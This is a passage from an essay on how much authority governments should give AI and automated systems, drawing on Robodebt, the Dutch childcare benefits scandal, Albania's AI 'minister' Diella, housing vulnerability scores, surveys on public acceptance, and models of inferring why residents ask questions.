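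Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can be made to answer for an automated system, though slowly. The government used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A royal commission questioned ministers and officials about the scheme years after the first demands went out. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) quotes the responsible agency as reporting, before the commission, that it had automated most of its claims processing and had handled 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. Those figures measure speed and do not show how many decisions were wrong.

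### The value of taking part

Some philosophers think taking part in politics is good in itself, as well as a way to get good policies. John Stuart Mill, whom Slater cites, thought a citizen with some power has to "weigh interests not his own". When Marta fills in her ballot, she at least has to read the line about wheelchair ramps. Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent. They add that agents trained on one survey treat their owners' views as fixed, whereas people who argue face to face sometimes concede a point.

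However, many people take little part in politics now. When the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that surveys people in many countries about AI, asked what stopped them from having a say in community decisions, 48.7 per cent of respondents said one of the main reasons was that their view would not change anything. A system that read and used everyone's opinion might give these people more influence than they have ever had. AI could also help them take part directly. In the same survey, 77.2 per cent said they would be more likely to join in a community decision if an AI sent them a report on how it would affect their household. These respondents were predicting their own behaviour, though, and people often overestimate how many meetings they will attend.

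The argument from participation is stronger for some decisions than for others. Nobody is worse off for not having a vote on the grade of road salt. But when residents argue about whether to build a youth centre or a pool, they learn what their neighbours need and may change their minds.

### Whoever owns the model

The argument that AI removes the motive for corruption is incomplete, because the company that supplies the software has private interests even though the software doesn't, and the model is a much more valuable target than a single council. Suppose the supplier updates the model in March and the ramps drop out of the recommended budget. Nobody may notice unless the town tests the old version against the new one. Someone who wanted to change the town's budget through bribery would once have had to win over five of its nine councillors, but anyone who can alter a model that 300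 towns use can influence 300 budgets at once.

Many people seem to distinguish between AI tools and their makers. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55 per cent of people trust AI chatbots, while about 34 per cent trust the companies that make them.

A town could reduce the supplier's power by running an openly available model on its own computers, where no outsider could suddenly change it. It could also compare the recommendations of several rival systems. Both are sensible, but control then passes to whoever writes the model's instructions, who may well be the treasurer. The people who supply the model's information also gain influence. A road builder, for example, could pay for a study that the model uses. Guerrero's remedy for capture, choosing legislators by lot, faces a similar objection. Slater reports the philosopher Lachlan Umbers's reply that rich interests would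 then turn to the experts who advise those legislators.

### Losing skill and leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of power that needs no corrupt supplier. It argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Because citizens could refuse, they could win concessions. If AI does more of the work and generates more of the revenue, a government depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. People could then keep the right to vote but lose much of the power that once backed it. Each step toward relying on AI may be sensible by itself, and competition puts pressure on anyone who holds back.

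Suppose the town holds four budget evenings a year. Attendance is poor, but a few dozen residents learn to read the accounts there, and the treasurer learns which cuts will draw a large crowd. Once a system can predict what residents want, the council cancels the evenings to save money. Ten years later, residents still have the legal right to take back budget decisions, but hardly any of them have ever read a budget.

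A defender of delegation can fairly answer that allocating €500,000 is a small part of public life. The town would still depend on its residents' taxes, and a good system might teach them more about the accounts than the evenings did. Kulveit and colleagues are also forecasting from how states have behaved in the past, and nobody has yet measured the process they describe. Their argument is weak against any single delegation but much stronger against a general habit of delegating, because a town that judges each proposal separately could approve twenty reasonable ones without considering their combined effect.

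### What people say they would accept

Dong and colleagues studied a choice that welfare agencies face between faster and more accurate decisions. Their three studies had 3,249 participants in all.

The first study, in February 2022, surveyed 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming welfare. The researchers told participants that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide an application, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject between 5 and 30 per cent more applicants. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, participants said whether they would "prefer a public servant or the AI program", on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

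On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. The second study, of 1,462 people in the UK, was about an actual benefit, Universal Credit, which about half of them were claiming. These participants would accept more wrongful rejections, 5 percentage points for each week saved, but the gap between claimants and others was almost the same, at 5.7 points.

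A gap of six points in a hundred is modest, but an average over the whole population would nearly hide it. If a fifth of people are claimants, the overall average is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and about 4.7 from the claimants'. An agency that designed its system around public opinion would mostly be following the views of people who never use it.

Sympathy with a group doesn't reliably correct misjudgments about what its members would accept. In the UK study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no clear difference.

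These results don't directly answer the question about Landru, because nearly every choice in the first two studies involved an AI that made more mistakes than a person. In the one UK case where the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. This suggests a mild preference for human decisions that performance doesn't explain, although participants may not have fully believed the figures. Telling some of them that claimants could appeal to a human made no significant difference.

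The third study, of 800 Americans in December 2024, compared AI programs only with each other, so it can't show whether people prefer a human. It found that claimants put about half as much weight on faster decisions as non-claimants did. The first two studies are also old for this subject, because they predate ChatGPT.

CIP's survey is more recent, and its question is more directly about government. In it, 36.6 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. CIP's account paraphrases the question without giving its wording or the possible answers, which makes the number harder to interpret. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds were under 35, and CIP warns against treating them as a nationally representative sample.

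Some other CIP figures appear inconsistent. CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its year, reports 58 per cent agreement with a very similar statement, but its index gives the same figure for people who *trust* chatbots more than their representatives. CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, says about 37 per cent believe AI could make better decisions than their government, so the 58 per cent figure probably belongs to the question about trust. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that agreement that AI could make better decisions rose slightly in each of three survey rounds in 2025.

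That result contrasts with the answers to another question in the same survey, about how people would most like their community to make its decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides on their behalf, and 8.4 per cent chose a human who does so, while 49.7 per cent wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. For spending local taxes, 47.8 per cent wanted help from an AI and 28 per cent wanted it from a human.

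Roughly ten times as many people thought that AI could decide better as wanted it to decide. The exact ratio means little, because one question asked people whether they agreed and the other asked them to pick a favourite among several options. But respondents seem to share Estlund's view that being right and being in charge are different things. Even when CIP told them to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because humans are the ones it affects.

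### A staged defeat

Surveys ask people about decisions in general, before anyone has lost. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it.

The researchers recruited 181 Americans and had them vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a chart that placed interviewees according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal, and could click on each one to hear them talk about their experiences. The four groups had the interview, the chart, both or neither. However participants voted, the researchers then told them that the majority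 had voted the other way.

The chart substantially raised people's trust in the decision, by 0.71 standard deviations, and their understanding of how the group reached it, by 0.77. Its effect on their willingness to abide by the result was smaller, at 0.34, and statistically uncertain. The interview alone made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust.

The chart also raised trust less among people who had given an interview. The effects above are for people who had not. Among those who had, the chart's effect on trust was 0.53 lower, at only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. With 181 people in four groups, this is only a hint, but a town that plans to interview all its residents should take it seriously. If the ramps don't get built, someone who talked for 45 minutes about her disability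 may be angrier than someone who ticked a box.

The researchers also interviewed 22 participants, and some of those who had seen no chart called the process a "black box" or thought it was rigged. But one participant who had seen the chart, and so knew the count, still complained that a majority is "not a reason", because it doesn't show whether the policy is good for business. This complicates Lazar and Manuali's claim that a majority vote gives losers an obvious reason to accept defeat, since some losers want to know how the others voted and some want an argument for the policy.

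The study didn't test consent to decisions made by AI. In every group, participants believed that other people had outvoted them, and AI only drafted the proposals and presented the voters. The study therefore can't show whether people would consent to a budget chosen by software as readily as to the same budget chosen by a council.

### What acceptance can establish

Fulay and colleagues had fixed the outcome, so no majority had actually defeated these participants. The voices were real, but the researchers chose which people appeared on the chart to make the results look plausible, so a supporter of the higher wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant suspected that the percentages were false, but felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles. This is a reasonable method for an experiment. It also shows, though the researchers don't draw this out, that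 people can come to trust a procedure more when it has done nothing to deserve it, and a government with a good interface could gain trust in the same way.

People's acceptance of a decision is evidence about their beliefs, but the decision may still be illegitimate. Easton's test for binding decisions has the same limit. Someone who has been refused help all her life may accept another refusal because she expects nothing else.

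Acceptance still matters in other ways. Dong and colleagues raise the danger that people who fear a system will wrongly accuse them of fraud may not apply for money they are entitled to. Even an accurate system then fails them. Acceptance is also part of conciliation, because a procedure meant to give losers a reason to accept defeat has failed if most of them can't see one. And if the town's residents vote to adopt a system, knowing how it works and able to withdraw later, they authorise it in roughly Slater's sense, which a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries can't do for them.

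A government can learn more from people's refusal of a system than from their acceptance. People may approve of a system out of habit or because a chart persuaded them, and a fair procedure needs more than approval. But if the people who depend on a service understand a system and still reject it, a government that imposes it can't claim to act on their authority, however well the system performs.

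This makes a simple town-wide vote a poor guide for the ramps. Suppose the council asks all 1,000 residents whether software should decide which kerbs to lower, and 700 agree. All 150 residents who asked for ramps could be among the 300 who don't. To find out, the council would have to count the answers of those 150 separately. It would also have to ask them directly, since the welfare studies suggest their neighbours would guess wrong.

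## Choosing how much authority to hand over

Residents who agree that software should help with the budget still need to know whether it will advise, propose, decide subject to veto or decide alone. Some governments have announced one level of authority for the software and given it another in practice, and some have given people a right to object that they had no practical way to use.

### Albania's minister for public tenders

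Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. AKSHI, the state agency that runs the website, developed the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that it would oversee all public procurement, the government's buying from private firms. An AFP report in The Journal, *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* (2025), described a larger role, in which Diella would take "all decisions on public tenders", the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts. Rama promised that this would make tenders "100% corruption-free".

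Taken literally, this was the highest degree of delegation. Until then, Diella had helped issue 36,600 documents and provided nearly 1,000 services on the website.

Diella's legal status was much more modest. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and that the president's decree didn't list Diella among the ministers. The decree instead gave Prime Minister Edi Rama responsibility "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, as quoted by The Independent.

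On 18 September the avatar addressed parliament in a recorded video. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that they then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a chamber of 140. That vote gave Rama a mandate of sorts, but not the authorisation Slater asks for, because nobody outside the government could have known what they were authorising. A month later DW found that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and saw no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision.

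In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril suggests that this kind of secrecy could make corruption easier, though he accuses nobody of it. When an official steers a contract to a friend, colleagues may notice. But if a system that nobody can inspect picks the winner, someone could alter its code or training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace.

Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating AKSHI itself. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under measures that included house arrest (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but had indicted none of them (IntelliNews, 2026, *Agency behind Albania's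 AI minister faces corruption investigation*, based on work by the OCCRP, an investigative network). The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders, and a September 2026 report by the Spanish news agency EFE, carried in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), found no sign that anyone had used its platform for irregularities. The allegations therefore concern the people who would control Diella, not how well it would judge a bid. AKSHI's leaders were accused of rigging tenders, but in February 2026, with the investigation under way, the agency was still planning a tender to modernise the country's procurement system, through which other tenders would pass. Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (2026)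 puts the planned spending for that year at 1.15 billion lek, or about €12 million.

A year after the announcement, outsiders could not identify any tenders that Diella had taken over. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the reporting network BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the autumn of the following year as the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

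Rama also presented a new model of centralised procurement in 2026. The Media and Information Agency's official summary, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. By that description, Diella would advise, or at most propose.

Rama's speech on the same page is harder to classify among the four degrees of delegation. He said that work on building the new electronic system was about to start, and that Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. But if officials evaluate the bids and Diella supervises them, there has to be a rule for disagreements. If the official's choice stands regardless, Diella only advises. If the official can't go ahead until Diella's objection is cleared, Diella has a veto over the official, which none of the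 four degrees covers.

Rama did retreat on secrecy. He announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes, and said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. He called this "contrary to what was said at the beginning", as quoted in Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. If this happens, it would answer much of Kayser-Bril's worry. It would also give losing bidders something like the checkable procedure that Lazar and Manuali want, although checking an award afterwards would not by itself let them stop it.

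Diella demonstrably helps people use a website. In a video message reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government claims more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents since the launch. Citizens can now describe what they need in ordinary language, and the assistant finds the service and prepares the document. This may be useful, but it does not involve allocating scarce resources.

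Some of Rama's other figures suggest that ordinary reform had already achieved a lot. Procedures without competition fell from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year, before any AI had evaluated a bid. But a rigged tender can have several bidders, so this figure would not reveal the kind of crime that the prosecutors allege.

Limiting an AI to advice doesn't help if the system barely exists, as in Romania's earlier, less ambitious project. The AI "councillor" Ion, launched in March 2023, was only meant to summarise citizens' wishes for the government. Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion was staged, and that its website stopped responding in early 2025.

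### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple division to estimate people's fortnightly earnings. Unemployment benefits depended on those earnings, but the tax office generally knew only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time.

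Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. Averaging therefore produces a debt she doesn't owe. The method works for people with steady earnings, but they are less likely to need unemployment benefit.

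The welfare agency then asked her to explain the discrepancy. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the agency could base her debt on the average. The decision was formally subject to veto, but the person accused held the veto. Officials had previously done more of the checking themselves, for instance by asking employers for records, and much of the expected saving came from no longer doing so.

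The Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

Many people had objected. The royal commission, whose July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. The proposal ministers approved the next year left out the warning. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so a person who won had her own debt reconsidered while the agency kept using the same calculation to raise debts against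 everybody else. The government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful only in November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court.

A right of appeal therefore isn't enough to correct a faulty rule. Someone who hears the appeals has to be able to change the rule, or at least suspend it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials applied the most damaging rule, and software helped them choose whom to investigate. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and later recovers any money they weren't entitled to. For years the tax authority treated entitlement as all or nothing. A family with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive €8,000 and owe the other €2,000. If it could prove paying only €1,500 of its share, the authority could demand the entire €8,000 back.

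When the authority suspected a childminding agency of fraud, it could also stop the benefits of all the agency's customers before investigating each family. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom lost their homes or spent years in debt.

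Here too, objections failed at several levels. Parents often couldn't learn which document was missing. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so even those who appealed usually lost. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't act on her memo. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that year.

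The software was a statistical model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory. The model couldn't refuse anybody a benefit, so its formal role was only advisory. But being picked for a check was itself a risk, because under the all-or-nothing rule a family could lose a year's money over one missing receipt that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

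Neither scandal involved advanced AI. The Australian calculation was simple arithmetic and the Dutch model was an ordinary risk score, so the cases are poor evidence of how accurately a modern system would decide. A language model could have detected from the Australian woman's employment records that she had lost her job in July. But it wouldn't have made the agency pass on its lawyers' warning or the Dutch court read the law differently. The institutions mishandled the answers they were given, and more persuasive answers might have made those failures harder to correct.

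### Scoring people for housing

Users of a score in homeless services in the United States changed it. Das notes that many of these services have measured vulnerability with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire about matters such as health, debts and experiences of violence. Das also notes that people have raised concerns about its validity. In a widely used version for single adults, scores run from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more points towards long-term supported housing, and a middling score towards temporary help with rent.

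A 2018 study led by the psychologist Molly Brown found that the questionnaire's scores were unreliable, as the same person could get a noticeably different result in a second interview. The following year, an analysis by the consultancy C4 Innovations found that white applicants tended to score higher than people of colour, which could give them priority for housing. Applicants also had an incentive to misstate their circumstances. Das cites reports from Los Angeles of people doing so to get a better score, and describes work on checking some answers afterwards to give applicants a reason to answer honestly. In December 2020 OrgCode, the firm that had helped to create the questionnaire, announced that it would phase out the tool.

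Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, had replaced it that summer with a model based on the county's own records. The model estimates how likely a person is to enter a psychiatric hospital, go to jail or visit an emergency room frequently if they remain without housing for the next year. Applicants no longer have to describe the worst events of their lives to a stranger to earn points.

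This is close to what Das recommends. He suggests that a vulnerability score is often meant to capture how a household would fare without support, and that predictions from administrative data may measure this more directly than a questionnaire. He also cautions that human behaviour is hard to predict, and that a model will be less valid for groups who seldom received a service in the past, since there is little data on how they fared with it. A man who avoids hospitals because he can't pay, or who arrived in the county last month, may look safe because he has left few records. The county keeps a separate assessment for people about whom it has too little data.

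The change also altered the definition of need. The questionnaire counted what people said had happened to them, while the model counts events that a hospital or jail records. Someone who would spend the year in constant pain under a bridge, but never go to a hospital or jail, may rank lower under the model. Measuring the model's accuracy can't settle whether that lower ranking is right.

In both versions the score informs a ranking, and staff can take account of other things. They may not do so, because a caseworker who passes over the person at the top of the list has to justify it to everyone else who is waiting. Some evidence from the same county's child-protection service is encouraging. A technical fault there led software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the system's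 recommendation when the score was wrong, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's history.

### What the degree should depend on

These cases suggest four questions to ask before deciding how much authority to give a system: how far its mistakes can be undone, how much people dispute its goal, whether anyone would notice an error, and whether the person in charge could realistically say no.

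Giving money back may not undo the harm of taking it. For the Dutch families, a refund in 2021 doesn't restore a home lost in 2014. The correction needs to come before the harm, and whether it does depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Under Robodebt, a person who ignored the letter could end up with a debt. If the agency had needed to prove the debt first, ignoring the letter would not have put her in debt.

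A government can give a system different degrees of authority depending on the answer it reaches. It could let software approve straightforward benefit claims by itself but only propose refusals, leaving the decision to an official. Some people will then receive money they shouldn't. This works less well for a fixed stock of flats, where wrongly accepting one applicant means turning away another.

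Where people dispute the goal, keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee a good choice. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on applicants' economic status as a sign of their worth to society. Nine councillors choosing between Ana, Bruno and Carla would also bring their own values, but residents can at least make them state their principle and vote them out over it. Once the council has publicly adopted a principle, a system can apply it, but until then the system would be choosing the principle as well as the ramp.

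Errors are easiest to notice when the loser has information and a reason to use it. A firm that loses a tender knows what it offered and can afford a lawyer. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors in the AKSHI investigation suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders. If they are right, the appeals were a serious obstacle. A homeless man whose score is two points too low is unlikely to notice, because he doesn't know what it should have been. Researchers discovered the problems with the questionnaire only by comparing many people's scores, so a town that wants to detect such errors must let outsiders make similar comparisons.

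People need time as well as legal authority to refuse a system's advice. Suppose the town's software issues spending decisions that take effect after fourteen days unless the council blocks them, and the council meets every thirty days. If the software issues decisions on random days, slightly more than half will take effect before the council meets, so the system decides those alone. An official who must approve 60 cases in an eight-hour day has a similar problem, with only eight minutes for each. She also needs information that the system hasn't already filtered, and some assurance that she won't lose her job the first time she wrongly overrules it.

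A cautious town might apply these considerations as follows.

| Decision | Can a mistake be undone? | Do people dispute the goal? | Would anyone notice? | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of road repairs | Usually, in next year's list | Little | Engineers can measure the road again | Decides subject to veto |
| Small hardship payments | A wrong refusal may not be | Little, once the rules are set | Refused applicants would, if told why | Decides alone to grant, proposes refusals |
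| Weekly hours of home care | No | Somewhat | Perhaps only the carer | Advises the carer |
| Choice among the five projects | Hardly, once built | Strongly | Costs yes, poor priorities less so | Proposes several budgets |

The last row uses "proposing" more loosely than its definition, which was to put forward one complete budget. With 23 affordable packages, the council could ask for the best budget under each of three or four principles and see what the losers would give up under each. If the council received only one recommendation, councillors would be approving or rejecting a choice of principle that they might not notice.

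The four considerations can also conflict. After a flood, sending a pump to the wrong street may ruin a family's ground floor, which seems to call for a human decision. But waiting for a committee to meet while the water rises also does irreversible damage. The town could let the system send out pumps by itself for the first night, under priorities the council agreed on before the flood, and let crews on the ground move any pump without asking.

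## Working out what a person means by a question

The town's system will depend on what residents tell it, however much authority it has. Few residents write to the council to set out their priorities, but many ask it questions. An AI assistant that answered thousands of these questions a year would build up a record of what residents were thinking about, and the council might be tempted to treat that record as evidence of what residents want.

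A question is weak evidence of what the person asking it wants, because people with opposite wishes can ask the same question. Suppose a town's pool is shut until somebody pays for the repair, and a resident asks, "What would it cost to close the pool for good?" She may want the council to give up on the pool and spend the €300,000 elsewhere. She may dread that outcome and want an argument against it. Or she may just be curious because she overheard two people discussing it.

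### What speakers leave out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words used. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that people in conversation normally assume that the other is cooperating. Each expects the other to give enough information and no more, be truthful, keep to the point and be clear.

In one of Grice's examples, a man is standing beside a car that has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if he thought it was closed, so the driver infers that he thinks it is open. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. It is weaker than a statement, since the passer-by could add "though it may be shut by now" without contradicting himself.

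An implicature is something the speaker intends the listener to work out. If a resident asks, "Does the council know there's no ramp outside the clinic?", she means the council to understand that she wants one, and an assistant that replied "yes" would miss her point. The resident who asks about the pool may not intend to convey anything about her own wishes. If she doesn't, a system that guesses them is inferring something she didn't tell it, as it might from her library record.

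### How a need becomes a question

Librarians have long dealt with people who ask for something other than what they need. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) draws on recorded interviews with special librarians, who serve organisations such as companies, and with other information specialists. It describes four levels through which a need passes as it becomes a question.

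Since the pool shut, Marta has felt stiff and rather low, without connecting this to anything. Taylor calls this the *visceral* need, which a person probably can't put into words. She expresses the *conscious* need when she rambles to a neighbour about her knees, the long afternoons and the women she used to swim with. With some thought she could arrive at a clear question, the *formalised* need, such as where a woman of 71 can exercise in company within walking distance. But the council's website has a page for each building and none for that question, so she types "pool reopening date". This is the *compromised* need, because she has recast her question to suit what the system seems able to deliver.

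The council receives only the compromised version. It may be right to count Marta's search as support for the €300,000 repair, since she approved the pool on her ballot. But a weekly exercise class in the library might meet much of the same need for very little money, and nothing in "pool reopening date" suggests such a class.

Taylor's librarians had many stories like this. One request for an address in a directory turned into a search for information about moulds. Another, for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week*, led to a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Taylor thought that people often can't define what they want but can discuss why they need it, and that they ask very specific questions as if ashamed of their ignorance. Most of the librarians therefore thought it critical to find out the reason for a request. One told him that getting the question in writing didn't help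 at all, because writing brings no feedback. A system that processes typed questions after the people who asked them have left can't get feedback either.

Taylor acknowledged that nobody had quantitative data on this process, and he based his account on what librarians told him. They also had more reason to remember the request for an address that became a search on moulds than the many requests from people who just wanted an address. A resident who asks which day the council collects the bins almost certainly just wants to know the day.

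### Reasoning back to the goal

Cognitive scientists have modeled mathematically how people infer the reason behind a question, as librarians try to do. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) begins with a study that the psychologist Herbert Clark published in 1979. Researchers telephoned liquor merchants and opened with either "I want to buy some bourbon" or "I've got $5 to spend". They then asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Merchants who had heard about the $5 were more likely to answer with a plain yes or no. The others more often gave the exact price, presumably because they thought the caller was shopping in general.

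In the model, a questioner has a private goal and chooses the question whose likely answer would tell her most about it, allowing for the effort of asking. The answerer reasons backwards from the question with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, called the prior, is how probable the goal was before anyone spoke. For each possible goal, the answerer multiplies the prior by the chance that a person with that goal would ask this question, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. He then picks an answer that is informative on average across the possible goals, with likelier goals counting for more.

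When Hawkins and colleagues applied this to the whiskey calls, the model gave the exact price with probability 0.18 after the general opening and 0.11 after the mention of $5. The merchants' answers shifted in the same direction, but the model's shift is small, and the researchers had chosen the priors themselves.

A stricter test used a game in which a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were behind four gates, and one player had to find a particular animal. That player could ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?". When the question was "dog?", the people answering strongly preferred to reveal the poodle, although a dalmatian is also a dog. A player looking for the dalmatian could have asked for it by name. A model that included this inference had a correlation of 0.95 with people's answers, compared with 0.80 for one that interpreted each question literally.

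The inference worked because the answerers knew what else the questioner could have asked. On a council website, this knowledge may not help much. If the menu's only question about the pool is about cost, swimmers and opponents of the pool will both click on it, so the click will hardly distinguish them.

People also adjust to an asker's purpose in ordinary situations. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) had participants reply to customers who wanted something that wasn't available. In one story, a customer asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Across 30 such stories, participants most often offered only the closest substitute, such as the iced coffee, and almost never the equivalent of the wine. When a second experiment kept the same options but changed the story to suggest a different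 purpose, participants tended to offer a different option.

Early models of this kind could consider only the goals that a researcher had typed in. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, instead used a language model to propose the goals and a formula to weigh the probabilities. Their best versions predicted people's replies at least as well as the hand-built model, and better than a single prompt that laid out the reasoning steps for the language model to follow. The language model was good at suggesting goals but less reliable at judging whether a reply was true in the situation.

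This would save a council from having to list every reason someone might ask about a pool. However, any reason the language model does not generate gets a probability of zero, even if many residents have it. The test also measured only whether the system replied as people do. It could not check whether the system had correctly inferred what the customers wanted, because the customers were fictional.

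### The pool question in numbers

The same formula applies to the question about closing the pool. Suppose an earlier survey found that 30 per cent of residents want the pool closed for good, 50 per cent fear that it will be, and 20 per cent have no view but might be curious. Suppose also that 20 per cent of those who want closure would ask the assistant what closure would cost, because they are the most eager to see the figures, and that 10 per cent of each of the other two groups would ask.

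| What the resident has in mind | Prior | Chance of asking | Prior × chance | Probability after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants closure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Fears closure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Merely curious | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.13, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. In a town of 1,000 people, 130 ask the question. Of those, 60 want closure, 50 fear it and 20 are curious.

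The most likely reading of the question is that the resident wants the pool closed, but that reading is wrong 54 per cent of the time. If the system logged each question as a wish for closure, it would record 130 supporters, 70 of them wrongly, and miss the 240 people who want closure but never asked.

Even a small error in the assumed rates could change the order of the readings. If 12 per cent of the fearful residents asked, instead of 10, the first two readings would tie, and no council knows such a rate to within two percentage points. The priors matter as well. A designer without a survey might treat the three groups as equally common, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with the goals in their model, which would raise the probability that the resident wants closure to 50 per cent.

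Extra context helps much more than a cleverer formula. Suppose the resident adds, "My daughter learned to swim there." Perhaps 40 per cent of the askers who fear closure would mention something like this, against 5 per cent of those who want closure and 10 per cent of the curious. Of the 130 people who ask, 25 would then add such a remark, and 20 of those 25 fear closure. One sentence about why she is asking therefore raises the probability that she fears closure from 38 to 80 per cent. Taylor's librarians tried to get this sort of information.

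The assistant doesn't need any of this to answer the question, because all three kinds of resident want the same figure. It needs to guess only if it does more, such as choosing which arguments to put beside the figure or telling the council what residents want.

### Who gets misread

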